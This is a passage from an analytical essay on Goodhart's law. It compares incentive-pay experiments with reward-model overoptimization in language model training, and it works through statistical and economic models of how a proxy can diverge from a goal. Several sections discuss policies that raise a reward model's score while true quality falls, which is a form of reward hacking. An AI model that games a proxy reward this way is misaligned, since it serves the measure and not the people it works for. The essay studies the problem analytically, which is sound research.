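|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best-fitting quadratic | 0.9 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 9.2 |

The scores never fall, but the fitted curve peaks at a bonus of about 4.2 and then declines. Its squared term is significant (p < 0.01), and its slope is 4.8 at the left end and −2.0 at the right. The downward slope is also significant (one-sided p ≈ 0.02), so these scores would pass Lind and Mehlum's test. The curve turns down because a quadratic is symmetrical around its peak, so it can fit the steep climb on the left and the flattening after it only by falling on the right.

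Simonsohn (2018) avoids this problem by not fitting a quadratic. His two-lines test splits the data at a break point and fits a separate straight line on each side. It finds an inverted U only if the left line goes up significantly and the right line goes down significantly. The choice of break point can affect the result, and Simonsohn's procedure moves it so that the line with the weaker evidence gets more of the data. The scores in the table above never go down, so no break point can produce a downward line on the right.

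With only three levels of pay, the same idea means comparing neighbouring groups, as in the last row of the table of Indian results. The step from 40 to 400 rupees passes, but the step from 4 to 40 fails. Someone relying on a squared term would have missed the failure. The three payments are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and the published averages and test statistics imply that a squared term on that scale would have a p-value of about 0.01. It would be significant because of the drop from 40 to 400 rupees alone.

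### Two payments, and an audience

Ariely and colleagues ran two further experiments in the United States. At MIT, 24 students did two tasks for four minutes each, once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. In the adding task they looked for the two numbers in a grid of twelve that added up to 10, and in the other they pressed two keys in turn as fast as they could. With the higher pay they earned a smaller share of the possible money in the adding task (p = 0.014) and a larger share in key-pressing (p < 0.001). The p-values are only a rough guide, because the reported tests have 91 degrees of freedom, which suggests that Ariely and colleagues treated 96 scores from 24 people as nearly independent.

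Key-pressing was the one exception among the nine tasks in the three experiments, and Ariely and colleagues had predicted it. They reasoned that more motivation should help with a task that needs only effort but can hurt performance on one that also needs thought. The results of the MIT experiment fit this reasoning. In India, they had thought that high pay might not harm the two memory games, but it appeared to harm them as much as the others.

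At the University of Chicago, 39 participants solved anagrams, sometimes in private and sometimes standing in front of the group. They solved 1.16 per trial in private and 0.67 in front of the others. They earned 33 cents for each anagram in both cases, so the size of the payment did not change, and this experiment is about being watched. Neither American experiment had a middle level, so neither could have found a peak. (Both MIT tasks began with an unpaid round, but it always came first and served as practice.)

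Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, later ran a larger trial of the adding task with 293 students in Chile, again with a low payment and one ten times as high. The 144 students in the baseline group knew nothing about the task when they signed up. They solved an average of 6.18 grids for the low payment and 0.36 fewer for the high one, a 6 percent decline that could well be chance (p = 0.176). Around 40 percent did better for the high payment. Under either payment, fewer than one in six solved the ten grids needed to earn any money for performance.

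Macera also recruited 84 students with a flyer that asked whether they were fast at adding up numbers, and let 65 others practise for up to 20 minutes. Those who answered the flyer did 12 percent better for the high payment than for the low one, and those who practised did 9 percent better. Both gains were significant. The baseline group had not clearly suffered any harm from high pay, so these gains don't show that self-selection and practice reverse such harm. The result for practice is easier to interpret because Macera assigned practice at random, whereas the people who responded to the flyer probably differed from the others in several ways.

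### Flat curves, and curves that start with a fall

The largest of these experiments found very little change in either direction. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong. In one, students had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, when the disease is rare and the test gives some false alarms. In another, they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. All students first answered some questions without pay. They were then randomly assigned to a second part in which they could earn up to either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger sum was more than a typical student in the sample received in a month.

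Students took about 40 percent longer to answer when the stakes were very high, but in five of the six types of task they made about as many errors as students with ordinary stakes. The exception was a test with questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, where very high stakes raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected a 25 percent improvement from no pay to ordinary pay, and another 25 percent from ordinary to very high pay.

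These results count against both a general rise and a general fall in performance. Enke and colleagues think that some of the problems were too hard for more effort to help, because people did not know how to approach them. That would also explain why performance did not collapse, since it may have less room to fall on problems that most people get wrong anyway. The students' longer response times show that they did not ignore the money, even though the curve is flat.

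Small payments can also make performance worse than no payment. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) in which students collected donations door to door. Those who received a small commission visited fewer houses and collected less money than those who received nothing. A common explanation is that a payment weakens people's own wish to help, and a small one does not make up for the loss. In *Experimental methods*, Gneezy warns more generally that low incentives can undermine motivation and that high stakes can make people choke under pressure. If both happened in the same task, performance would fall, rise and fall again as pay increased. An experimenter who started with small payments instead of no payment might see a simple hump, and one who stopped before the stakes were high might see a U.

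Studies comparing performance pay with no performance pay provide good evidence that it raises output. Macera cites a review of 17 field and laboratory studies in which such pay raised output by 0.36 standard deviations on average. But the tasks and people in these studies differed from those in the experiments where very high pay did harm. Combining the rise from one group of studies with the fall from the other can produce an inverted U that nobody has observed.

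Two lines of research come closer to observing a mechanism. In task-switching experiments from 2023, 254 participants in all switched between tasks for no reward, a medium reward or an extreme one. Overall, they did better the more they could earn. Their performance followed an inverted U, rising and then falling as the reward grew, only when the money lay on the table in front of them. So the size of the reward alone did not produce the peak, and seeing the cash may have mattered.

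The other case involves monkeys that had to make fast, precise movements. TecScience reports that they succeeded more often for moderate or large rewards than for small ones, but did worse when offered a rare "jackpot". The researchers also recorded activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that prepares and directs movements. As the reward grew, this activity moved into the range in which the monkeys performed best, and then past it. This is better evidence than a curve alone, because the researchers measured a possible cause along with the performance. That possible cause lies in how the animal prepares to move, and it does not depend on a poor measure of success.

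### The rewarded score and the goal

In India, the rewarded score itself fell. People won a smaller share of the money on offer because they packed fewer frames and remembered fewer lights, which were the things they were paid for. The same is true of the adding task at MIT and of the monkeys' movements. In the reward-model experiments, the rewarded score was the proxy, and it kept rising while the gold reward fell. The Indian curve therefore has the shape of the gold line, but it measures the rewarded score, which has to keep rising for there to be proxy-goal divergence.

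Scores in the Indian games also had little room to diverge from the goal. A player could get nine pieces into the frame only by fitting them in, and the experimenters had no further goal that the score was meant to represent. John and colleagues say proxy failure requires that agents can raise the proxy without serving the goal. Teachers who drill old test papers can do this, and so can workers who move effort from unpaid tasks to paid ones, but it is hard to see how someone throwing balls at a target could.

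None of these experiments with three or more incentive strengths recorded both the rewarded measure and a separate, unrewarded goal. Enke and colleagues recorded response times as well as correct answers, but response time is a sign of effort rather than a goal in itself. The fundraising experiment recorded the number of houses visited and the amount of money collected, and both went down. But the students earned their commission on the money collected, which was also what the charity wanted.

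## Listing the mechanisms that produce a rise and a fall

A curve can rise and then fall for ordinary reasons. Suppose an activity has a benefit that grows steadily and a harm that starts small but grows faster and faster. The net benefit rises until one more step adds more harm than benefit, and then it falls. Salt in soup and fertilizer on a field both work this way.

A good fit to a parabola near the peak adds very little information. At the top of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so the height close to the top depends almost entirely on how sharply the curve bends there. If the peak is at x = p and has height h, the curve near it is approximately h − c(x − p)², where c is half the rate at which the slope is falling. This is a parabola, whatever formula the curve really follows. (The exceptions are curves with a corner at the top or an unusually flat top.)

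Here are four formulas that all peak at x = 1 with a height of 1:

| Formula | x = 0.7 | x = 1 | x = 1.3 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − (x − 1)²/2 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| x(1 − ln x) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.61 | −0.30 |
| x times e to the power 1 − x | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 2x/(1 + x²) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Between x = 0.7 and x = 1.3, the four formulas never differ by more than 0.02, which the scatter in most experiments would hide. At x = 3, their values range from −1 to 0.6. The formula x(1 − ln x) is the reinforcement-learning formula from the 2022 reward-model experiment with both constants set to 1. Someone with data only from around the peak could not tell it from the other three. Data from further out could identify the formula but might still not identify the cause, because two of the mechanisms below lead to the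 same equation.

### Choosing by a noisy score

Suppose the head teacher who hires by interview now uses a score that is the candidate's teaching skill plus an independent error, with skill and error both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any score is skill, so a candidate who scores 2 has an expected skill of 1, and one who scores 8 has an expected skill of 4. As before, expected skill keeps rising with the score and never falls.

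Now suppose that 1 percent of interviews go badly wrong, perhaps because the interviewer mixes up the notes, and that the error in these interviews has a standard deviation of 10. In a faulty interview, skill makes up only 1/101 of the score on average. The expected skill at a given score therefore depends on how likely it is that the interview was faulty:

| Interview score | Chance that the interview was faulty | Expected skill |
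|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.87 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 |

Faulty interviews are rare, but almost all of the very high scores come from them. At a score of 6, for example, the expected skill is 0.094 × 3 + 0.906 × 0.059, or about 0.34. The curve peaks at about 1.9, near a score of 4.3, and then drops almost to the average of all candidates. Nobody has cheated or changed their behaviour. (Past a score of about 7.5 the expected skill creeps up again, by roughly 0.01 per point, because even a faulty score contains a little skill.)

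The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out the consequences for several kinds of error. A simple example has two candidates, a good one with a skill of 1 and a poor one with a skill of 0. To clear a bar of m, the good candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 and the poor one needs an error of at least m. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to clear the bar. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger value t with probability 1/t^2.5.

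| Bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, the good candidate's advantage keeps growing as the bar rises. With exponential errors the advantage stays the same, so once the bar is high enough, the average skill of those who pass stops changing. With power-law errors, which have a heavy tail, the advantage disappears, so a very high bar admits people almost regardless of skill, and their average skill falls back to that of all applicants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also tried log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed but less so than a power law. In their numerical calculations the goal rose, fell and rose again, but they could not prove this and warn that the numbers may be unreliable.

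For power-law errors, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of the options than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this minimum share is 48 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply only to errors with such heavy tails. In the interviews with purely normal errors, the correlation is about 0.71 and there is no minimum share.

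El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system in which users' stated tastes drift towards what the system shows them. They chose among 100,000 versions of the system using a measure that underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version that scored best on the measure had a real satisfaction score of 986, while the best version had 56,539. The errors in this simulation appeared to be heavy-tailed too.

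### Heavy tails and reward models

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso apply the same reasoning to the training of language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They show that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, choosing answers with ever higher proxy scores eventually brings the expected goal back to its starting level. If the error is independent of the goal and has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

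They also show that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't reliably prevent the damage. Suppose the starting policy gives answers with a proxy score above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that gives such answers with probability 1/t instead raises the average score by about 1 point or more. This takes about 0.08 nats of KL divergence at t = 100 but only about 0.002 nats at t = 10,000, so the same gain requires less divergence as the answers become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues call policies "catastrophic Goodhart" if they reach an arbitrarily high proxy score this way while doing no better on the goal than the starting policy.

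But heavy tails probably do not explain the curves from the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed, independent errors should not make the goal fall, so they suspect that the errors in the 2022 experiment depended on the quality of the answers. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones or that a better search would have found higher scores.

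An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how such dependence can work even when the errors are normal and average zero. In terms of the interviews, suppose the interviewer judges very good and very poor teachers perfectly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 about anyone whose skill is between −1 and 1. The expected skill is then 0.89 at a score of 1.5, 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.29 at a score of 4. Teachers whose skill really is 4 are so rare that someone with that score is almost certainly a middling teacher who got lucky. At still higher scores the expected skill rises again and approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling teachers are the most likely of them to score that high. The paper's main point still holds, since the expected skill stays limited even though the errors are light-tailed.

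Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify outcomes by what happens in the limit of extreme optimization:

- There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy remains informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- The effect is benign if the goal approaches its maximum even though its correlation with the proxy, among the options still under consideration, goes to zero.
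- It is weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- It is strong if the goal approaches its minimum.

In their example of the strong case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is small. Among options with an error above t, the average goal is (s/t) to the power k, where s is the smallest possible error and a larger k means a lighter tail. With s = 1 and t = 10, the average is 0.01 if k = 2 and 0.001 if k = 3. So a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster here, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

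These categories do not correspond to curve shapes. The interviews with 1 percent faulty scores count as benign because expected skill eventually grows without limit, although it first drops from 1.9 to less than 0.1. The curve also rises and falls with power-law errors and a bounded goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case weak because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called the same case strong because their test is whether the correlation turns negative.

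### A neglected feature that competes for the same resource

A proxy with no random error can still produce a rise and a fall if it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several features of the world and an AI system whose objective covers only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources. In the paper's example, the designer of a recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimizes only revenue and engagement. Total value to the designer rises, then levels off and falls as resources move away from diversity and well-being.

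In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. It has two good things, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Neth calls the two things happiness and beauty, but x could equally be marks in a reading test and y the pleasure children take in books.

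An optimizer that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources, so 4 units are still free. It can use these to increase x without decreasing y. Once they are gone, x can increase only if y decreases. Each extra unit of x takes twice as many resources as the one before, so y has to fall by more each time.

| | Start | Free resources used up | y reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y, from (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 3.58 and 3 | 4.25 and 0 |
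| Goal | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x and y, from (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4.25 and 0 |
| Goal | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Both curves rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. But someone who starts from (2, 2) ends slightly better off than they began, so the fall does not always cause a net loss.

The shape also depends on the route the optimizer takes. The table assumes that it uses the free resources first, but the model does not specify an order. If x and y changed together along a straight line from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), the world would stay within its resources and x would still rise throughout, but the goal would fall from the first step. Along a straight line from (2, 2) to the same end point, the goal would rise steadily from 4 to 4.25. One model with one proxy can therefore produce a hump, a steady fall or a steady rise.

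### When neglect does harm

For a large class of cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at the best possible proxy score, every neglected feature ends at its minimum. If a neglected feature were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how much the neglected features matter, and Neth compares three conditions.

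Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition, compactness, requires that, for any level of the goal, the states that are at least that good and that the resource constraint allows form a closed and bounded set, even if one ignores the minimum values of the features. Under this condition, the goal can end up arbitrarily low if the minimum of some neglected feature is low enough. Neth objects that real minimums may not be that low. His example satisfies compactness, but the optimizer that starts from (2, 2) still ends with a higher value of the goal than it started with, because y can't go below zero. He also objects that compactness excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm in such a world.

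He therefore proposes two replacements. Minimal balance holds if at least one neglected feature is above its minimum in every state where the goal is at its best. Complete optimization of the proxy then misses the best state. In the example, the goal is highest, at 6.64, when x = y = 3.32, so minimal balance holds from either starting point. Actual balance is a stronger condition, which holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. With y at zero, the goal can be at most 4.25. Actual balance therefore holds at (3, 3), where the goal is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where it is 4.

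If actual balance holds, complete optimization of the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. Neth points out that this result covers only the long run, and that the goal might fall immediately. His conditions therefore imply a loss at the end but not a rise before it. Whether they hold also depends on where the optimizer starts and on what people value, and we can't infer either from the shape of a curve.

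### The worker with two tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure and reward. A small model of this kind shows what happens as the reward grows.

A teacher puts effort x into lessons that raise test marks and effort y into the school library. She enjoys both, and each unit of effort is worth 3 to her. The school adds a bonus of w for each unit of x. Effort is tiring, and the two kinds together cost her (x² + y² + xy)/2. The last term means that more work on one task makes the other more tiring. She does best where an extra unit of either kind of effort brings her exactly as much as it costs, which gives

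- 3 + w = x + y/2
- 3 = y + x/2

and therefore x = 2 + 4w/3 and y = 2 − 2w/3. Suppose children learn to read well only if they get both, so that the goal is x times y.

| Bonus w | Rewarded effort x | Unrewarded effort y | Goal xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The goal equals 4 + 4w/3 − 8w²/9, where w is the bonus. This is the simple formula aw − bw² plus a constant. The goal peaks at a bonus of 0.75, while the rewarded effort continues to rise after that. If the goal were x + y instead, it would rise throughout, because the teacher adds more effort to x than she takes from y. The goal can fall only if the neglected task matters more as she puts less effort into it.

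Neth's optimizer and this teacher differ internally but share the same causal structure. In both, the goal depends on two features that compete for something in limited supply, but the reward depends on only one of them. Strengthening the reward first draws in idle effort or resources, then takes them from the neglected feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their model as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for a situation in which one party acts on behalf of another with different interests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also relates the design of AI rewards to the principal-agent literature, including Holmström and Milgrom's work.

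This makes the neglected feature the best candidate for a real common mechanism. It applies to some employees and possibly to language models, and for both it suggests measuring and rewarding the missing feature. Showing that it operates in a language model, though, would require identifying the neglected feature and what it competes for. It might compete for probability, since a policy can make one kind of answer more likely only by making others less likely. This mechanism does not explain why players in the games in India did worse at the highest pay, because they had no unpaid task to take effort from.

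### Impaired execution under pressure

Performance may also fall because people try harder but execute less well. Suppose performance is effort multiplied by skill, and skill starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of effort, because higher stakes increase effort but also make people's hands shake. With effort e, performance is e(1 − e/10), or e − e²/10. It rises from 1.6 at an effort of 2 to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls back to 1.6 at an effort of 8. This equation has the same form as the one for the teacher's bonus, although it involves no second task or proxy.

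More generally, performance peaks where a small increase in the stakes raises effort by the same percentage as it lowers skill. If higher stakes raise effort by 10 percent and lower skill by 5 percent, performance improves by 4.5 percent. If they lower skill by 20 percent instead, performance drops by 12 percent. Higher stakes can only worsen the performance of people who are already trying as hard as they can, which would produce a fall without a rise, as in the Indian experiment. Performance on a task that needs hardly any skill, such as pressing two keys in turn, would only rise.

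### Overfitting to a finite sample

Overfitting, the starting point of Sohl-Dickstein's argument, can happen even when the objective leaves nothing out. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the model can't represent the best solution, estimation error because the data are limited, and optimization error because training does not find the best fit. They stress that a finite sample, unlike the other limitations, changes the objective itself. Training then optimizes for the best fit to the sample, which differs from the best solution for the world.

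Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers whose true values are 3 and 0, but by chance the sample fits best with 3 and 1. Both numbers start at 0, and training moves them towards the sample's values. The first has a strong effect on the data, so training corrects it ten times as fast as the second. The table shows the error, which is the sum of the two numbers' squared distances from either the sample's values or the true ones.

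| Training time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the sample | 10 | 2.04 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| True error | 9 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The model learns the real pattern early and the random quirks of the sample later. Its true error is lowest at about time 3, while its error on the sample keeps shrinking. If one plots accuracy instead of error, true accuracy rises and then falls while the proxy, accuracy on the sample, keeps improving, which is why Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. With enough data, the best values for the sample approach the true ones and the late decline disappears, but more data does not fix an objective that neglects a feature. If the objective leaves out the library, test papers from more children will not add it.

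Overfitting does not always end in a decline, either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. Maier and colleagues argue that under strong optimization a harmful divergence is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because every trained model differs somewhat from what its developer intended. The mathematical results above do not establish such a default. In them, the outcome depends on the tails of the errors and on how the errors relate to the goal, so the size of a discrepancy does not by itself determine how much harm it does.

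### Averaging over different people

A group's average performance can rise and then fall even if no one's performance in the group does both. Suppose half the group performs at 1 when pay is low and at 2 when pay is moderate or high. The other half performs at 2 when pay is low or moderate and at 0 when pay is high. The average rises from 1.5 at low pay to 2 at moderate pay, then falls to 1 at high pay.

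| | Low pay | Moderate pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second half | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

Average performance peaks at moderate pay, although no individual's performance has a peak. Half the group performs better with higher pay and never worse, while the other half never performs better. An employer who concluded from the average that everyone works best for moderate pay would be wrong about both halves.

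Experiments that give each person only one level of pay, like the one in India, can't rule this out, because nobody's performance is observed at the other levels. Testing the same people at every level would help, as long as practice and fatigue did not distort the results. Averaging can also hide peaks. If everyone has one, but at very different levels of pay, the average may be almost flat. The reward-model curves are averages too, over prompts. (Psychologists had a long dispute about averaging in learning curves.)

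### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification sorts Goodhart effects by how the relation between proxy and goal breaks down. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize it:

- In the regressional kind, proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, so choosing by the proxy partly means choosing the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
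- In the extremal kind, optimization leads to a range where proxy and goal are related differently than in ordinary cases.
- In the causal kind, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not bring it about, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged.
- In the adversarial kind, other agents game the proxy.

The interviews with normal errors are an example of the regressional kind and show no fall. Adding a few faulty interviews changes the relation between score and skill at high scores, which fits the description of the extremal kind, although only the noise is different. The neglected feature is also hard to classify, because a teacher who drills old test papers for a bonus belongs under the adversarial kind, while an optimizer without motives that shifts resources in the same way fits better under the extremal kind. So the four kinds do not correspond one to one with causal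 arrangements, and none of them implies a particular curve. Impaired execution and averaging do not fit any of the four, because neither requires a proxy that has diverged from a goal.

Gao and colleagues use the classification to interpret their own results. Since normally distributed noise alone would not have made the gold reward fall, they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They expect that most of the fall comes from the extremal kind, caused by answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. They also see a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the proxy fails to account for features that matter. They do not expect the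 adversarial kind to play a part, because they consider the models in their experiment too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

They present this interpretation as an expectation, not a measured result. It fits their finding that larger reward models reduced the fall, if larger models also judge unfamiliar answers better. It is also compatible with Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that the errors depend on the quality of the answers, since unfamiliar answers with inflated scores may tend to be bad. But it attributes the fall to the limits of what a reward model has learned, and nothing in the Indian games corresponds to those limits.

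A rise-then-fall curve is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a Goodhart effect. With exponential errors, the proxy stops being informative and the goal levels off without falling, while a neglected feature can lower the goal from the first step. Trembling hands, or a mixture of people who respond differently to pay, can produce the full curve even when nothing is wrong with the measure.

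## Weighing the shared shape as evidence

A match between two curves can be evidence of a common mechanism even though other mechanisms produce the same shape. The Bayes factor measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the match if the curves share a mechanism, divided by its probability if they don't.

Suppose for now that both fields really do show rise-then-fall curves. The following inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

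- If a common mechanism is at work, the probability that both fields show such a curve is 0.9.
- If separate mechanisms are at work, the probability is 0.6 for the incentive experiments and 0.7 for reward-model training. The causes are unrelated, so the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.42, or about 2.1. Someone who initially thought separate mechanisms were four times as probable as a common one had prior odds of 1 to 4 for a common mechanism, or a probability of 20 percent. Multiplying those odds by the Bayes factor gives about 0.54 to 1, or 35 percent. This person should now consider a common mechanism more probable than before, but still less probable than separate mechanisms.

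The 35 percent depends heavily on the starting odds. From even odds, the same curves would give 68 percent. *Critical Notice*, a review of a book on evidence by the philosopher Elliott Sober, points out that any choice of prior probability is often arbitrary. Some philosophers therefore compare only how probable the observations are under each hypothesis. People who disagree about the starting odds can still agree on the Bayes factor, so it is the better measure of what the curves contribute.

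The factor depends mostly on how often the shape would turn up anyway:

| Chance of the shape in each field, if mechanisms are separate | Chance of both | Bayes factor | Probability of a common mechanism, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 90 | 96% |

The top two rows look more realistic than the bottom two because so many ordinary mechanisms produce a rise and a fall. With the inputs in the second row, the factor would be only 1/0.42, or about 2.4, even for a law that guaranteed both curves.

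A defender who claims the factor of 2.1 also has to accept that other results would count against the law. If the probability of two rise-then-fall curves is 0.9 under the law, the probability of any other result is only 0.1, compared with 0.58 under separate mechanisms. Such a result would have a Bayes factor of 0.1/0.58, or 0.17, and would lower the probability from 20 to 4 percent. The best-known pay experiment, the one in India, may be such a result, because it shows a fall without a clear rise. The defender can reply that the law also allows for curves that only fall, but then the 0.9 must be lowered, which makes a match weaker evidence.

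### Choosing cases by their shape

The calculation assumes that someone picked the two experiments before looking at their curves. Suppose instead that each field has five independent experiments, and a writer picks one from each field whose curve rises and then falls. If the mechanisms are separate, the chance that at least one of the five incentive experiments has such a curve is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. For reward-model training it is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8 percent. The writer is almost certain to find a matching pair whether or not the fields share a mechanism, so the Bayes factor is about 1 and the probability of a shared mechanism stays at about 20 percent.

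Both fields have curves of several shapes to choose from. One of Yerkes and Dodson's three sets of mice showed no peak, and the results from Nairobi were mostly flat. Some reward-model runs level off, and others get worse from the start.

A writer could also look through graphs from many subjects and choose two fields because their curves look alike. If the odds of 1 to 4 already describe pairs found this way, the match should not change them. If they describe pairs of fields in general, the factor of 2.1 still applies, but the odds are probably far too high. For example, if 1 in 100 of all the pairs the writer might have looked at has a common mechanism, only about 2 percent of the matching pairs do.

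Sohl-Dickstein and John et al. found most of their cases differently, by looking for stories of measures that went wrong, which usually included no curve. Their lists may still be selective in another way, because people rarely write about a proxy that worked.

### Bread prices and sea levels

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that an improbable coincidence must have a common cause. Sober's counterexample, in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), is two quantities that keep rising for unrelated reasons. Over the eight years in his figures, the sea level in Venice rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread in Britain from 4 to 20.

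| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, but any two series that rise fairly steadily would be strongly correlated, so this is weak evidence of a link. Year-to-year changes are a better guide because they leave out most of the shared upward trend. Their correlation is 0.47, which could easily be chance with only seven changes.

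Philosophers have defended Reichenbach's principle in several ways. San Pedro (2010), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, discusses Kevin Hoover's reply that the figures show an association in a sample, which is not yet a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Daniel Steel accepts the correlation but attributes it to mixing data from different periods. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences.

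San Pedro also draws on a mathematical result that, for any finite set of correlations, the probability model can be enlarged to contain an event meeting Reichenbach's formal conditions for a common cause. It is therefore easy to posit a common cause but hard to show that it corresponds to something real. San Pedro considers this a fair worry but thinks it can be answered. The same worry applies to any unified law, including one based on "optimization pressure", a term broad enough to cover both a bonus and a training run.

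A rise followed by a fall is a somewhat more specific pattern than a steady rise. But the more common it is among unrelated systems, the less a match between two fields suggests a common mechanism.

### Which matches count for more

*Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) analyzes a similar problem in biology, which is how strongly a trait shared by two species supports a common ancestor over separate ones. In the simplest case, where any common ancestor would be very recent, the Bayes factor is about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. A trait with a probability of 0.9 gives a factor of 1.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives a factor of 100.

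For an older ancestor, their simplest model gives

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt)

where t is the time since the ancestor lived and r is the rate at which the trait changes. The last term shrinks as time passes, because later changes wipe out what the two species inherited. Once it has dropped to 0.5, the rare trait still gives a factor of about 50, while the common one gives 1.06.

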